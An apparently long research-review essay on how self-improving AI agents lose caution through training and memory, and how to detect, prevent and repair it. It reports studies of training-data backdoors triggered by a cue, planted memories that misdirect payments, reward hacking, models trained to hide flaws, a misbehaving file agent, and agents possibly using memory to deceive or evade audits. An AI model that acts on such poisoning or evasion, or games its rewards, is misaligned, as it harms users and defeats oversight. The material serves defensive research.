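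Weight updates can also damage a model suddenly. One of the models that Wang and colleagues trained by self-distillation collapsed during a single stage and then only repeated a formatting command. Their tests measured abilities and not refusals, but a model in that state has no useful values left either. Developers who test a self-training agent only occasionally, because they assume it will decline slowly, risk missing a sudden collapse.

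### Weights and memory on the same test

The headline figures from Shao and colleagues make memory look far more dangerous. Refusals fell by 45 points with stored strategies, while safe responses fell by only 4.5 points in the self-trained 7B model. But those figures come from different tests. The malware requests are the one test that the researchers used for both routes:

| Refusals of malware requests (%) | Route | Before | After |
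|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Weight updates | 31.3 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Weight updates | 32.5 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Memory | 46.3 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Memory | 99.4 | 54.4 |

On this test, the losses are much closer, at 31 and 28 points for weight updates and 34 and 45 for memory. The self-trained models could hardly have lost more, because they started out refusing less than a third of the requests.

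Even this comparison is unfair to both routes, because the models differ in size and in how well their developers had trained them to refuse. The two small models practised on problems they had invented, the 72B model stored its work on short programming exercises, and the largest model drew its strategies from real software projects. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would give two copies of one model the same harmless tasks, train one copy on the results, store the results for the other, and stop when both had become equally good at the tasks.

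## Can a person read what the agent has learned?

Training and memory can both make an agent less cautious without anyone intending it, so a developer would like to detect the change by inspecting what the agent has learned. Recent experiments suggest that reading an agent's memory reveals less than people usually assume, and that examining its weights reveals more. Agents often ignore the content of the plain-text memories that are easiest to read, while some kinds of training leave traces that an outsider can decode among the billions of unlabeled numbers in the weights.

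### Scrambling an agent's memory

A reader can learn about an agent's conduct from a note only if the note affects that conduct. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* by damaging memories before agents read them. (ExpeL and the study of benign tasks are separate papers whose first authors are also named Zhao.) The more the damage changes an agent's behavior, the greater the agent's experience faithfulness.

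| Change to the memory | Stored episodes | Reflections |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Whole section left out | Whole section left out |
| Empty | Heading with nothing under it | Heading with nothing under it |
| Shuffled | Steps in random order | Not used |
| Corrupted | Not used | Error codes in place of some words |
| Irrelevant | Episodes from unrelated tasks | Remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion." |
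| Filler | Not used | Strings of symbols |

The experiments covered four memory systems. Two of them, ExpeL and ReasoningBank, appeared in earlier sections. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a compact set of tips and code fragments that it updates as it works, and G-Memory is a shared memory for a team of agents. Across these systems, the researchers used 13 models, from the tiny Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The nine benchmarks included factual questions, household tasks and websites.

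Agents usually did worse when the researchers damaged their episodes. With G-Memory and Qwen3-235B, agents succeeded at 78.4% of household tasks. Success fell to 47.8% when the researchers replaced the curated episodes with irrelevant ones, but only to 77.6% when they replaced the reflections with symbols. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps of the agents' own past episodes cut success from 75.4% to 47.0%. Part of these drops may have come from misleading examples rather than the loss of useful ones, but either way the agents were using what they read.

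ReasoningBank gives the cleanest test of reflections because it supplies no episodes that could mask their effect. Removing the reflections lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success on all four websites. But corrupted reflections, irrelevant ones and strings of symbols worked about as well as the originals, and sometimes slightly better. The pattern was similar with Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models. Much of the benefit apparently came from having any text at all in that part of the prompt.

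That result is strange and calls for caution. ReasoningBank reported a gain of about 8 points with the same Gemini model. Each website here has only 106 to 187 tasks, so noise could hide the loss of such a gain on any one site, but the loss should still have shown up as a fairly steady decline across four sites and four models. The corrupted reflections are also a weak test, since the printed example remains quite readable with a few words missing. Irrelevant text and symbols are better tests. The study also didn't include long lists of specific guidelines like IBM's, which helped far more than a dozen general rules did. The finding probably applies best to short, general advice.

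Larger models succeeded more often, but all six Qwen3 models remained much more sensitive to damaged episodes than to damaged insights. Size could have made a difference because each model in ExpeL writes its own insights, and a better model should write better ones.

### Why reflections had so little effect

Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that many reflections are too vague or too poorly matched to the task to help. They examined web tasks that an agent completed without reflections but failed with them. Sometimes the agent drifted toward a task that the lesson suggested, sometimes it trusted a lesson that didn't match the page, and sometimes it jumped to a conclusion without checking. In one case, a user wanted the names and prices of Anker chargers. The agent typed a query into the search box but never submitted it. It saw unrelated products, applied a remembered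 lesson about incomplete search results, and told the user it had found no such chargers. Without the lesson, it pressed Enter and found them.

Models may also favor the text closest to the decision. The researchers used gradients to estimate how strongly each part of the context affected the output in five Qwen3 models. Reflections had little influence at any layer, episodes had a moderate influence, and the record of the current task dominated in the later layers. However, they measured this only right before the agent's last action, when a lesson about how to begin might already have influenced earlier actions.

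The remaining explanation is that some tasks don't need memory. On two sets of questions that require several facts, Qwen3-32B with ExpeL answered 62% and 48% correctly, and damaging either kind of memory changed those scores by no more than 5 percentage points. The model could apparently rely on what it had learned in training.

The form of memory that is easiest to read may explain the least about what the agent does. Suppose the file agent's memory contains "Ask before changing files you do not own", and the agent asks. The agent might have asked anyway because of its training, and it might keep asking if someone replaced the note with symbols. A manager who reads the note will naturally credit it, but the only way to find out whether it mattered is to replace it and check whether the agent still asks.

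### What a success rate can miss

The study defines faithfulness by changes in behavior but mostly measures changes in success rate, which can stay the same when an agent's values change. For example, an agent that asks the colleague and one that overwrites her spreadsheet may both send the forecast on time.

Even for skills, a lesson can change what an agent does without changing its average success rate. If the lesson makes ten tasks succeed and ten others fail, the rate stays the same. The agent that gave up on the chargers referred to a numbered memory item as it did so.

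There is also direct evidence that reflections can affect values. ReasoningBank's lessons made GPT-4o behave less safely on web tasks, while padding of the same length hardly did. The faithfulness study used similar filler but had the opposite result.

The two findings may be compatible. A capable model hardly needs a lesson about searching a shop's website. But its training doesn't show whether a particular user wants to be asked before the agent acts, so a note about this may determine whether the agent asks. This would fit the earlier finding that OpenAI's models followed critiques about people's preferences almost completely and resisted some critiques about medical facts. If so, notes about values may reflect the agent's behavior more faithfully than notes about skills do. To check, a researcher could repeat the filler and irrelevant conditions and count how often the agent asks or refuses.

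### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Nobody can read a weight update by looking at the numbers, but a developer who still has the old model can compare how the two versions process the same text. As a model reads, each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave models the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts before and after narrow fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at the middle layer:

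δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

They translated δ into words by inserting it into a prompt and reading the likely next tokens. They also amplified δ by adding a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model wrote. When they did this to a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it pitched high-growth stocks instead.

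An agent based on GPT-5 then used this evidence to infer what each of 33 models had been trained on. After also asking the models five questions, it identified the broad subject for 91% of them. An agent without the evidence did so for 39%, even after asking 50 questions. Both agents did worse on details. The first earned at least four points out of five for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

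These models were unusually easy to read because their training data was uniform. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, in every setting they tried their agents on average failed to identify even the broad subject. The broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. A developer who trains on file incidents along with thousands of ordinary tasks should therefore expect a faint trace at best. The trace might also reveal the subject without the lesson, because words about colleagues and shared folders would fit both an agent that had learned to ask and one that had learned to overwrite.

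### Directions for character traits

To learn which way a model has moved, researchers can define a direction in its activations for a trait such as honesty. They prompt the model to show the trait, prompt it to show the opposite, and subtract one average from the other:

d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

The model's movement along that direction after k steps of training is

Δs = (h_k − h_0) · d

where h_k and h_0 are its average activations on the same neutral prompts after and before training. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked seven traits this way: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion weights and took a reading every ten steps. A small statistical model, fitted on other training runs, turned the seven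 movements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. An alarm went off when the prediction passed 6%.

On unseen datasets, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous versions, or about four out of 217, and raised a false alarm for 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came by the time the model's answers crossed the same threshold.

The monitor is impressive as an alarm but gives only a limited picture of what the model learned. Most of the movement was along a single axis. In Llama and Gemma, training on harmless mathematics and training on bad medical advice moved the model in almost the same direction, and differed mainly in how far. Distance along that axis was not enough to identify misalignment either, since two Llama runs that had moved equally far gave misaligned answers 4.0% and 29.2% of the time. The monitor could distinguish those runs only by using all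 seven traits, and Nghiem and colleagues think it may need to be refitted when the model or training method changes.

Other work also suggests taking care when interpreting a single direction. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that, in 24 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, a shared effect of fine-tuning made up about half of each model's shift. Traits that were opposites in behavior did not appear as opposite directions. If the same holds for caution about files, training an agent to ask and training it to overwrite could produce similar internal changes. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether a map of trait directions still holds after fine-tuning.

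Researchers can also use software to find the directions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that had become more active in versions of GPT-4o trained on bad advice. One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the models trained on bad advice behave better.

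The change in this one feature separated every misaligned model in the analysis from every aligned one. When 5% of the training data was bad, the feature had also already risen while the usual test questions still showed no misalignment. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that the further training data pushed a model along an "evil" direction, the more strongly the trait appeared after training. A developer could use that to screen data before training.

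Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy. They already knew what misbehavior to look for, a grader could spot it without much sampling, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. A developer who doesn't suspect that the file agent has become careless with colleagues' work wouldn't know what to look for. The tools can also mislead. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), some apparent differences between two models can come from how researchers train the network that compares them.

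### Asking the model what changed

Perhaps the most appealing idea is to have the model explain its own training. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 small weight updates, each giving a model a favorite topic that came up only if the user's message began with a secret code. They then trained one additional adapter on most of these updates. With this adapter attached, a model could answer when asked what topic it had been trained on.

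On 100 new updates, the answers from two small models averaged 4.76 and 4.82 for accuracy on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with about 1.2 without the adapter. But when the updates taught news stories instead of favorite topics, the scores dropped to 1.25 and 1.08. A version of the adapter trained to report the secret code failed on all 100 updates with each of five models.

That last failure matters a lot for values, because a developer needs to know the conditions as well as the behavior. The report "I ask before overwriting files" is much less reassuring if the agent stops asking an hour before a deadline and can't tell anyone that it does.

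Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method to a 70-billion-weight Llama model and a much wider range of trained behaviors. They tested it on 56 models trained to have hidden problems, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to confess them. An investigating agent with access to the self-reports found the problem 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool. It had ten guesses per model, so a person acting on its list would have had many wrong guesses to rule out.

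False reports are the method's main weakness. With the adapter, a model often reports behaviors that come from the adapter's training examples. The reports can also describe symptoms but miss their cause. One test model had learned dozens of habits that exploited the biases of a reward model. Over 100 questions, it reported 16 of 52 habits with the adapter, compared with two without it, but never mentioned that it was trying to get high scores.

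In these experiments, researchers had deliberately trained in the behavior that the model was supposed to report. The worry with the file agent is more often a side effect. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied side effects in 213 fine-tuned models that people had published online for all sorts of purposes. They measured whether each had become safer, riskier or neither in 13 categories of harmful request, then trained an adapter to make the models report the change. The table compares the reports with a rule that always gives the commonest answer:

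| Correct direction of change (%) | Qwen3-14B, self-report | Qwen3-14B, commonest answer | Gemma3-12B, self-report | Gemma3-12B, commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 72.6 | 64.6 | 60.6 | 53.7 |
| Familiar models, new categories | 66.9 | 43.7 | 61.2 | 45.0 |
| New models, new categories | 56.3 | 48.4 | 51.9 | 51.0 |

The self-reports beat the simple rule by the widest margin on models that the adapter had trained on, but a developer has already tested those models. The last row shows the hard case, a new model that may have changed in a way nobody thought to measure. In that case, the reports were somewhat better than the simple rule for Qwen3 and almost no better for Gemma3.

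### Too many records, and too many combinations

Stored episodes do well on both counts so far, because a person can read them and agents use them, but their number is a problem. In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025), the computer scientist Chad DeChant expects agents eventually to operate for decades and thinks complete raw records, especially video, would often be too large to store and search. Developers will probably compress them, so people will be reading summaries again.

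Retrieval adds to the problem because an agent sees only a few records at a time. In the faithfulness experiments, ReasoningBank retrieved three memory items per task. A store of 1,000 items contains about 166 million possible sets of three. The agent would never retrieve most of those sets, but a reader can't easily tell which ones it would. A log of what the software retrieved for each decision would help, but only after the agent has acted.

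The records can also have an effect together that none has alone. DeChant compares a set of recalled episodes to the examples people put in a prompt. A few hundred such examples can override a model's safety training, and he suggests that an agent could assemble a set like this by accident. Someone who checked the records one at a time might approve them all, because each one, such as an uneventful sales report, could look harmless.

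A record can also omit what made an action acceptable. In DeChant's example, a household robot sees its owner go to the apartment next door to borrow sugar. When someone later asks it to bake cookies, it tries to do the same, without understanding that its owner needed the neighbor's permission to go in. A person could read the robot's record of the owner's visit and find nothing wrong with it.

### DeChant's principles for memory

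DeChant sees such unpredictable behavior as one of four risks. Memory could also help an agent deceive people, since a lasting deception requires keeping track of what it has done and what it has told them. He cites an experiment in which GPT-4 deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. An agent might also retain things its user wanted kept private. Finally, it might learn when safety audits happen and what they contain, which would help it evade them.

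He also thinks memory could make agents safer, because nobody can watch everything they do. Good records would let people monitor an agent, check that it is serving its intended purpose and work out why it acted as it did. He proposes four principles for getting these benefits while limiting the risks.

People should be able to interpret an agent's memories, either by viewing the text or images directly or through accurate summaries and answers to questions such as "What was different this time?" As the faithfulness study shows, a memory can be interpretable and still have little effect on the agent's decisions.

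Users should be able to add and delete memories. They may want to delete private information or the memory of an action the agent should not repeat. They may also want to add an episode the agent never experienced, as an example to follow or avoid.

Memories should be in a separate store that people can detach from the rest of the system. Otherwise users could not delete them completely, and DeChant notes that methods for removing information from weights are unreliable. Separation also lets people withhold an agent's history from it. This is the easiest kind of information to withhold, because an agent with internet access can look up almost any public fact but not its own history.

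Finally, agents should not be able to edit their own memories. If an agent's reward depends on results that it reports from memory, it could get more reward by changing the memory than by doing better work. DeChant acknowledges some tension between this rule and giving users free control over the agent's memories.

The last principle is the hardest to reconcile with how agents now use reflections. ExpeL's list of insights, for example, changes whenever the model edits or downvotes an entry. A developer could let the model keep revising its reflections and still protect the evidence by storing a read-only copy of the original episode with each one. A person who doubted the rule about other people's files could then check what had happened to the spreadsheet.

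## What happens when the experience itself is wrong or planted?

The agent can use a stored record to determine what happened to the spreadsheet only if the record is right. If the colleague retypes her lost edits without complaining, the record still describes a success, and nothing in memory contradicts it. An outsider who wanted the agent to overwrite files could try to create the same kind of false record deliberately.

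*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that an error in a fixed database affects only the step that retrieves it, while errors accumulate once an agent rewrites its own memory, but reports no experiment. Other work suggests that errors accumulate as soon as an agent adds its own work to the store, even without rewriting.

### Episodes that get copied

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned the path of a self-driving car, and one identified attacks on networks of smart devices. When a retrieved task closely resembled the new one, the agent's output usually resembled the old output too, which the paper calls experience-following. This helps when the old output was right, but when it was wrong,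 the agent tends to repeat the mistake. Once the software stores the new result, the next similar task can retrieve two faulty records instead of one.

To isolate this effect, they let the driving agent retrieve the same situations but replaced its stored paths with correct ones. The corrected version did better from the start. Its lead kept growing when the agent stored everything or when a language model chose what to store. When the software stored only paths close to the correct answer, the lead shrank and eventually disappeared.

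| Success rate (%) | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of correct examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Store everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Store what a model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| The same, with deletion | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Store what matches the true answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| The same, with deletion | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

Deletion here means removing a record that the agent has retrieved several times with poor average results. It helped all three agents when the judge was accurate, but it hurt two of them when the judge was a language model, probably because the model discarded good records. The accurate judge imitated careful human review by comparing each output with the known answer, which a deployed file agent doesn't have.

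The weighted average from the earlier example shows how quickly a false success can change an agent's conduct. With three records in the store, the estimate for overwriting was −0.06, so the agent asked. Now add a record of overwriting another colleague's file, wrongly marked +1, with a similarity of 0.9:

(0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 1) / 2.6 ≈ +0.31

The agent now overwrites the file. If nobody complains, it stores another false success and the estimate rises to +0.49. One justified complaint about a similar file then lowers the estimate only to +0.18, so the agent needs a second complaint before it goes back to asking.

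A record can also be right at first and become wrong when the world changes. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents whose experience was out of date. They succeeded 46% of the time after doing the earlier task themselves. When researchers instead wrote the history of that task, agents succeeded 88% of the time if it included a step that checked the result, and 58% if it didn't. The agents copied the check, with 84% checking their first action after reading a history that included it, compared with 30% after doing the earlier task themselves. Experience-following can therefore spread careful habits as well as errors. The result also suggests that experiments with tidy, hand-written memories may make agents look safer than they are.

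### Rules that produce their own evidence

Suppose the agent concludes from the false success that colleagues don't mind if it overwrites shared files. It follows this rule for a month, nobody complains, and it records thirty episodes of apparently successful overwriting. If someone deletes the rule and the agent draws fresh lessons from its records, it may well write the same rule again.

In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction. (They are a different group from those who ran the self-distillation and "toxic persona" studies.) Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores episodes and outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, the agent retrieves a few similar episodes. It either reads them directly or has the model write guidance from them: action patterns that worked, an overall strategy, or mistakes to avoid. The software discards the guidance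 when the task ends.

A selector chooses among these four options using the results of up to ten similar past tasks. Each option gets the score

average reward + c √(log N / n)

where N is the number of similar tasks and n is how many of them used that option. The added term gives rarely tried options a chance, and c sets how large a chance. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus 0.05 if writing guidance took an extra call to the model. More similar and more recent tasks count for more in the average.

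The researchers compared this design with agents that kept episodes, lessons or both. After ten rounds of practice, all the agents attempted household, shopping and science tasks that they had not practised:

| Success rate (%) | Episodes | Lessons | Both | Reflexion | Lessons discarded after use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 45.3 | 46.3 |
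| Llama-4-Scout, science | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 22.8 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 87.3 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 47.3 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, science | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 33.9 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, household | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 98.0 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, shopping | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, science | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 |

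Discarding lessons gave the best result in seven of the nine settings. The two exceptions were with Gemma, where Reflexion did better on household tasks and keeping both kinds of memory did better on science tasks, but by margins smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Adding stored lessons to stored episodes usually made agents worse. When the researchers changed only whether the agent kept its guidance for later, keeping it cut Llama's success on household tasks from 54.7% to 26.7% and lowered results by 3 to 12 points in the other three settings they tried.

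The evidence that error reproduction explains these results is much weaker. The researchers flagged a lesson as suspect if agents succeeded less often on tasks where they retrieved it. In most settings, lessons drawn from episodes where agents had used a suspect lesson were more often suspect themselves. But a lesson could be flagged just because agents retrieved it on hard tasks, and the audit doesn't include the number of lessons in each group.

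Two smaller tests raise further doubts. Giving an agent deliberately wrong skills lowered its success rate on 30 tasks only from 23% to 20%. When the researchers gave the Anti-Persistence agent stored lessons that GPT-5.5 had screened, its success rate at shopping fell from 56% to 44%. The screening may have missed errors, or even correct lessons may do harm because the model wrote them for a different task, a problem that fresh guidance avoids.

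The remedy also leaves the thirty episodes of overwriting in place. Temporary guidance drawn from them could still lead the agent to overwrite again and store a thirty-first episode.

### When the agent judges its own work

An agent that misunderstands a rule during a task may misunderstand it again when it writes the lesson. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tries to pay for a changed booking with travel certificates, which the rules forbid. After the system rejects the payment, the agent decides that it did the steps in the wrong order and saves advice to reorder them and try again. The paper calls this the self-confirmation trap.

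Three annotators checked lessons from simulated retail tasks on which at least one attempt had failed. When the agent reflected on a single attempt and saved the result directly, 22% of its lessons endorsed one of its own errors. The share was 16% with ReasoningBank and 11% with a version that compares four attempts by the same model.

It fell to 5% when Zhu and colleagues separated the roles. Two different models each attempted the task twice, a third compared the attempts and proposed lessons, and the software saved a lesson only if both original models approved it. This vote rejected 88% of the wrong lessons and 18% of the correct ones. On new customer-service tasks, the success rate was 76.4% without memory, 76.5% with direct self-reflection, and 85.1% with the reviewed lessons.

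In selected cases where an agent retrieved a bad lesson, it repeated the error in 50% of runs, compared with 30% when the researchers withheld the lesson. Reviewers can all agree on the wrong lesson if they see only that the forecast went out on time.

A correct verdict doesn't guarantee a sound lesson either. *Hippo* (2026) describes a task that asked which of a user's software projects had more than 100 stars, where the right answer was none. An early version of the system showed that answer to the lesson writer, which saved advice to report "N/A" if no project passed the threshold but included no reliable way to check. The system retrieved this lesson for three related tasks and failed all eight attempts at each, because suitable projects did exist. A later version saved a procedure for sorting the projects and checking their stars, and all 24 attempts succeeded. The developers changed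 two things between the versions, so the case doesn't show which change mattered.

Sometimes an experience misleads an agent through bad luck alone. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models a choice between two tools, with a log showing which was more reliable. The better tool then failed by chance, and each model wrote a lesson using ReasoningBank's instructions. A fresh session of the same model saw the log and was told about the failure. It picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson in its context, but only 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant note instead.

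Some of those choices were defensible, since a recent failure can signal a continuing fault. The effect was 18 points when the log left that possibility open and 4 points when it included a statement that failures were independent. Six models showed a clear effect, while the Claude and GPT models showed little or none. A neutral writing instruction that let the model conclude that nothing needed to change cut the overall rate from 11.6% to 3.1%. The file agent could need this option. If it asks a colleague who happens to be at lunch and the forecast goes out late, the right lesson may be that asking was still correct.

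### Errors that become dispositions

With weight updates, an error in the reward directly changes what the agent tends to do. The toy agent with two weights overwrites the colleague's spreadsheet 73% of the time. If a scorer checks only that the forecast went out and gives overwriting a reward of +1, one update with a step size of 1 raises that rate to 82%. The same update raises the rate at which the agent overwrites its own draft from 62% to 68%.

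In language models, such errors can spread much further. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad advice produced broad misalignment, just as fine-tuning on bad advice does. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a similar effect from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Fixing the flaws reduced the misalignment. So did inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the task calls for the unwanted behavior, so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit.

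A very small amount of bad data can misalign a model if it trains on nothing else. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples, or 295, had at least as large an effect. Training on 1%, or 59 examples, had little effect unless the researchers repeated them, and then the effect depended heavily on which 59 they chose.

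Correct examples mixed in with the bad ones seem to offer some protection, though it is uncertain how much bad data it takes to cause misalignment. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. Their charts show noticeable moral misalignment only when more than three quarters of the data was wrong, but they warn in their conclusion that 10% is already dangerous.

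Stopping early may also help. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models learn to write insecure code before they become broadly misaligned. Training GPT-4o at 3% of the usual learning rate removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the performance on the task. This is hard to reconcile with the result from Paulo and colleagues, because their 295 examples amount to only about 18 updates, although openly bad advice may generalize faster than insecure code. If the task itself is wrong, such as one that rewards overwriting files, stopping early can limit how far the habit spreads, but the agent still learns it.

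### Planted memories

Someone who wants to plant a memory may need no access to the agent at all. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) simulated an office assistant over 60 sessions, with an attacker who controlled only some of the documents the assistant read. The assistant took its own notes from them, and between 1 and 40 sessions later, a user made a request that depended on the same subject. Motwani ran 150 planted items past each of six models, and counted an attack as successful if the item led to a wrong action such as a misdirected payment:

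| | Attacks that succeeded, no defense (%) | Source labels shown (%) | Source rules enforced (%) | Requests completed correctly without asking, no attacker: no defense → enforced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 5 | 100 → 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 100 → 86 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 0 | 95 → 86 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 0 | 98 → 86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 | 100 → 86 |
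| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 89 → 86 |

Most of the difference between undefended models came from what they saved. Llama saved every planted item and Haiku saved 6% of them, but Haiku also failed to save most of the genuine payment details that arrived in documents.

Each memory had a label showing whether it came from the user or from outside. When both kinds were available and the model used one, it always chose the user's. The labels failed when the model had only an outside memory. A file agent that already has the user's complaint in memory might therefore resist a planted note about shared folders, while one with no record of the user's wishes might follow it.

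Under enforcement, the software blocked any action based on an outside memory until the user confirmed it. The remaining attacks on Llama succeeded because the simulated user approved one bad request in ten. When the user approved half of them, the attack success rate on Llama rose to 15%. The drawback was that the user also had to confirm genuine facts once, such as a supplier's new bank account.

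Labels without enforcement sometimes reduced unassisted success more. Gemini's success rate fell from 100% to 70% because the software merged notes on the same subject and gave each merged note the trust level of its least trusted part. The user's own statements then counted as outside information and eventually expired. Any system that condenses several episodes into one reflection faces a similar problem, since a single sentence may mix sources that deserve different amounts of trust.

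The planted items were simple and did not adapt to the defense, so Motwani treats the results as a lower bound on what attackers could achieve. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) adds that attack success rates can understate the harm, because planted text that crowds out genuine memories can make a memory store useless even if the agent never does what the attacker wanted.

Defenses may appear less harmful when the agent only answers questions. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four on harmless conversations and found no detectable loss of accuracy. Two of the defenses never intervened. Another withheld at least one memory from 15% of questions, and an audit of 50 withheld memories found good reason to withhold only two.

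### Planted training data

To tamper with a model's weights, an attacker has to get text into its training data. This is feasible for initial training, which draws on the public web. Fine-tuning data is usually harder to reach, but if a developer trains on an agent's own episodes, anyone whose documents the agent reads gains some influence over the training.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch. About 250 planted documents were enough to make every model produce gibberish in response to a particular cue, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. When the researchers fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests unless the cue was present, the number of planted examples also mattered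 more than their share of the data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) qualifies this somewhat, finding that a model's sensitivity to poisoning depends on its size and how far along its training is.

Clean data seems to protect less here than against ordinary bad advice. Good career advice directly contradicts bad career advice, but ordinary text doesn't show the model how to respond to a cue that the text never contains. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the planted behavior faded only slowly. The model also behaves normally without the cue, so standard tests can easily miss the problem.

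Clean data can even make the planted behavior stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on planted examples that had no visible effect alone. When they added clean examples of the same kind, a harmless test behavior appeared in up to 72% of responses to the cue. They suggest that the contrast between planted and clean examples helps the model connect the behavior with the cue instead of with the task as a whole. So if a developer trains a test model on a suspicious batch of data and sees nothing wrong, the batch may still be unsafe to mix with the rest of the data.

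## Can a bad lesson be undone?

Suppose a developer finds out that the file agent has been overwriting colleagues' work because of one false record of success. The developer could delete the record, try to remove whatever the agent learned from it, or restore the agent to its state before the record existed. The cost and precision of each repair depend on whether the lesson is in text or in weights:

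| Repair | Episodes and reflections | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the record | Cheap, but copies and conclusions may remain | Deleting the training example leaves the weights unchanged |
| Remove its effects | Requires finding and rebuilding everything derived from it | Requires retraining, or an approximation that may not last |
| Restore an earlier state | Exact, but loses later memories | Exact, but loses later training |

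A repair is complete if the agent then behaves like one that never had the experience.

### Deleting text

Getting a memory system to delete something can be hard. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested what happens when a user asks an agent in conversation to forget something. In most of the systems, the request changed nothing in the store. The simplest system had no way to delete anything and saved the request as another memory. Other systems "forget" by making old memories less likely to come up, but Ding and colleagues point out that the right query can still retrieve them. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) found that one version of mem0, a memory system for agents, writes the text of a deleted memory into its history table.

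Deleting a record also leaves behind any summaries made from it. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted random codes in users' past conversations and had software summarize the key facts. When they deleted a code only from the original conversation, the agent still revealed it in about 20% of cases, as often as with no deletion. Rewriting the summary from the cleaned conversation, deleting the code from the summary, or blanking the code out each reduced this to zero. The lesson that colleagues don't mind losing their edits would probably be harder to find than a random code, because it could be worded in many ways.

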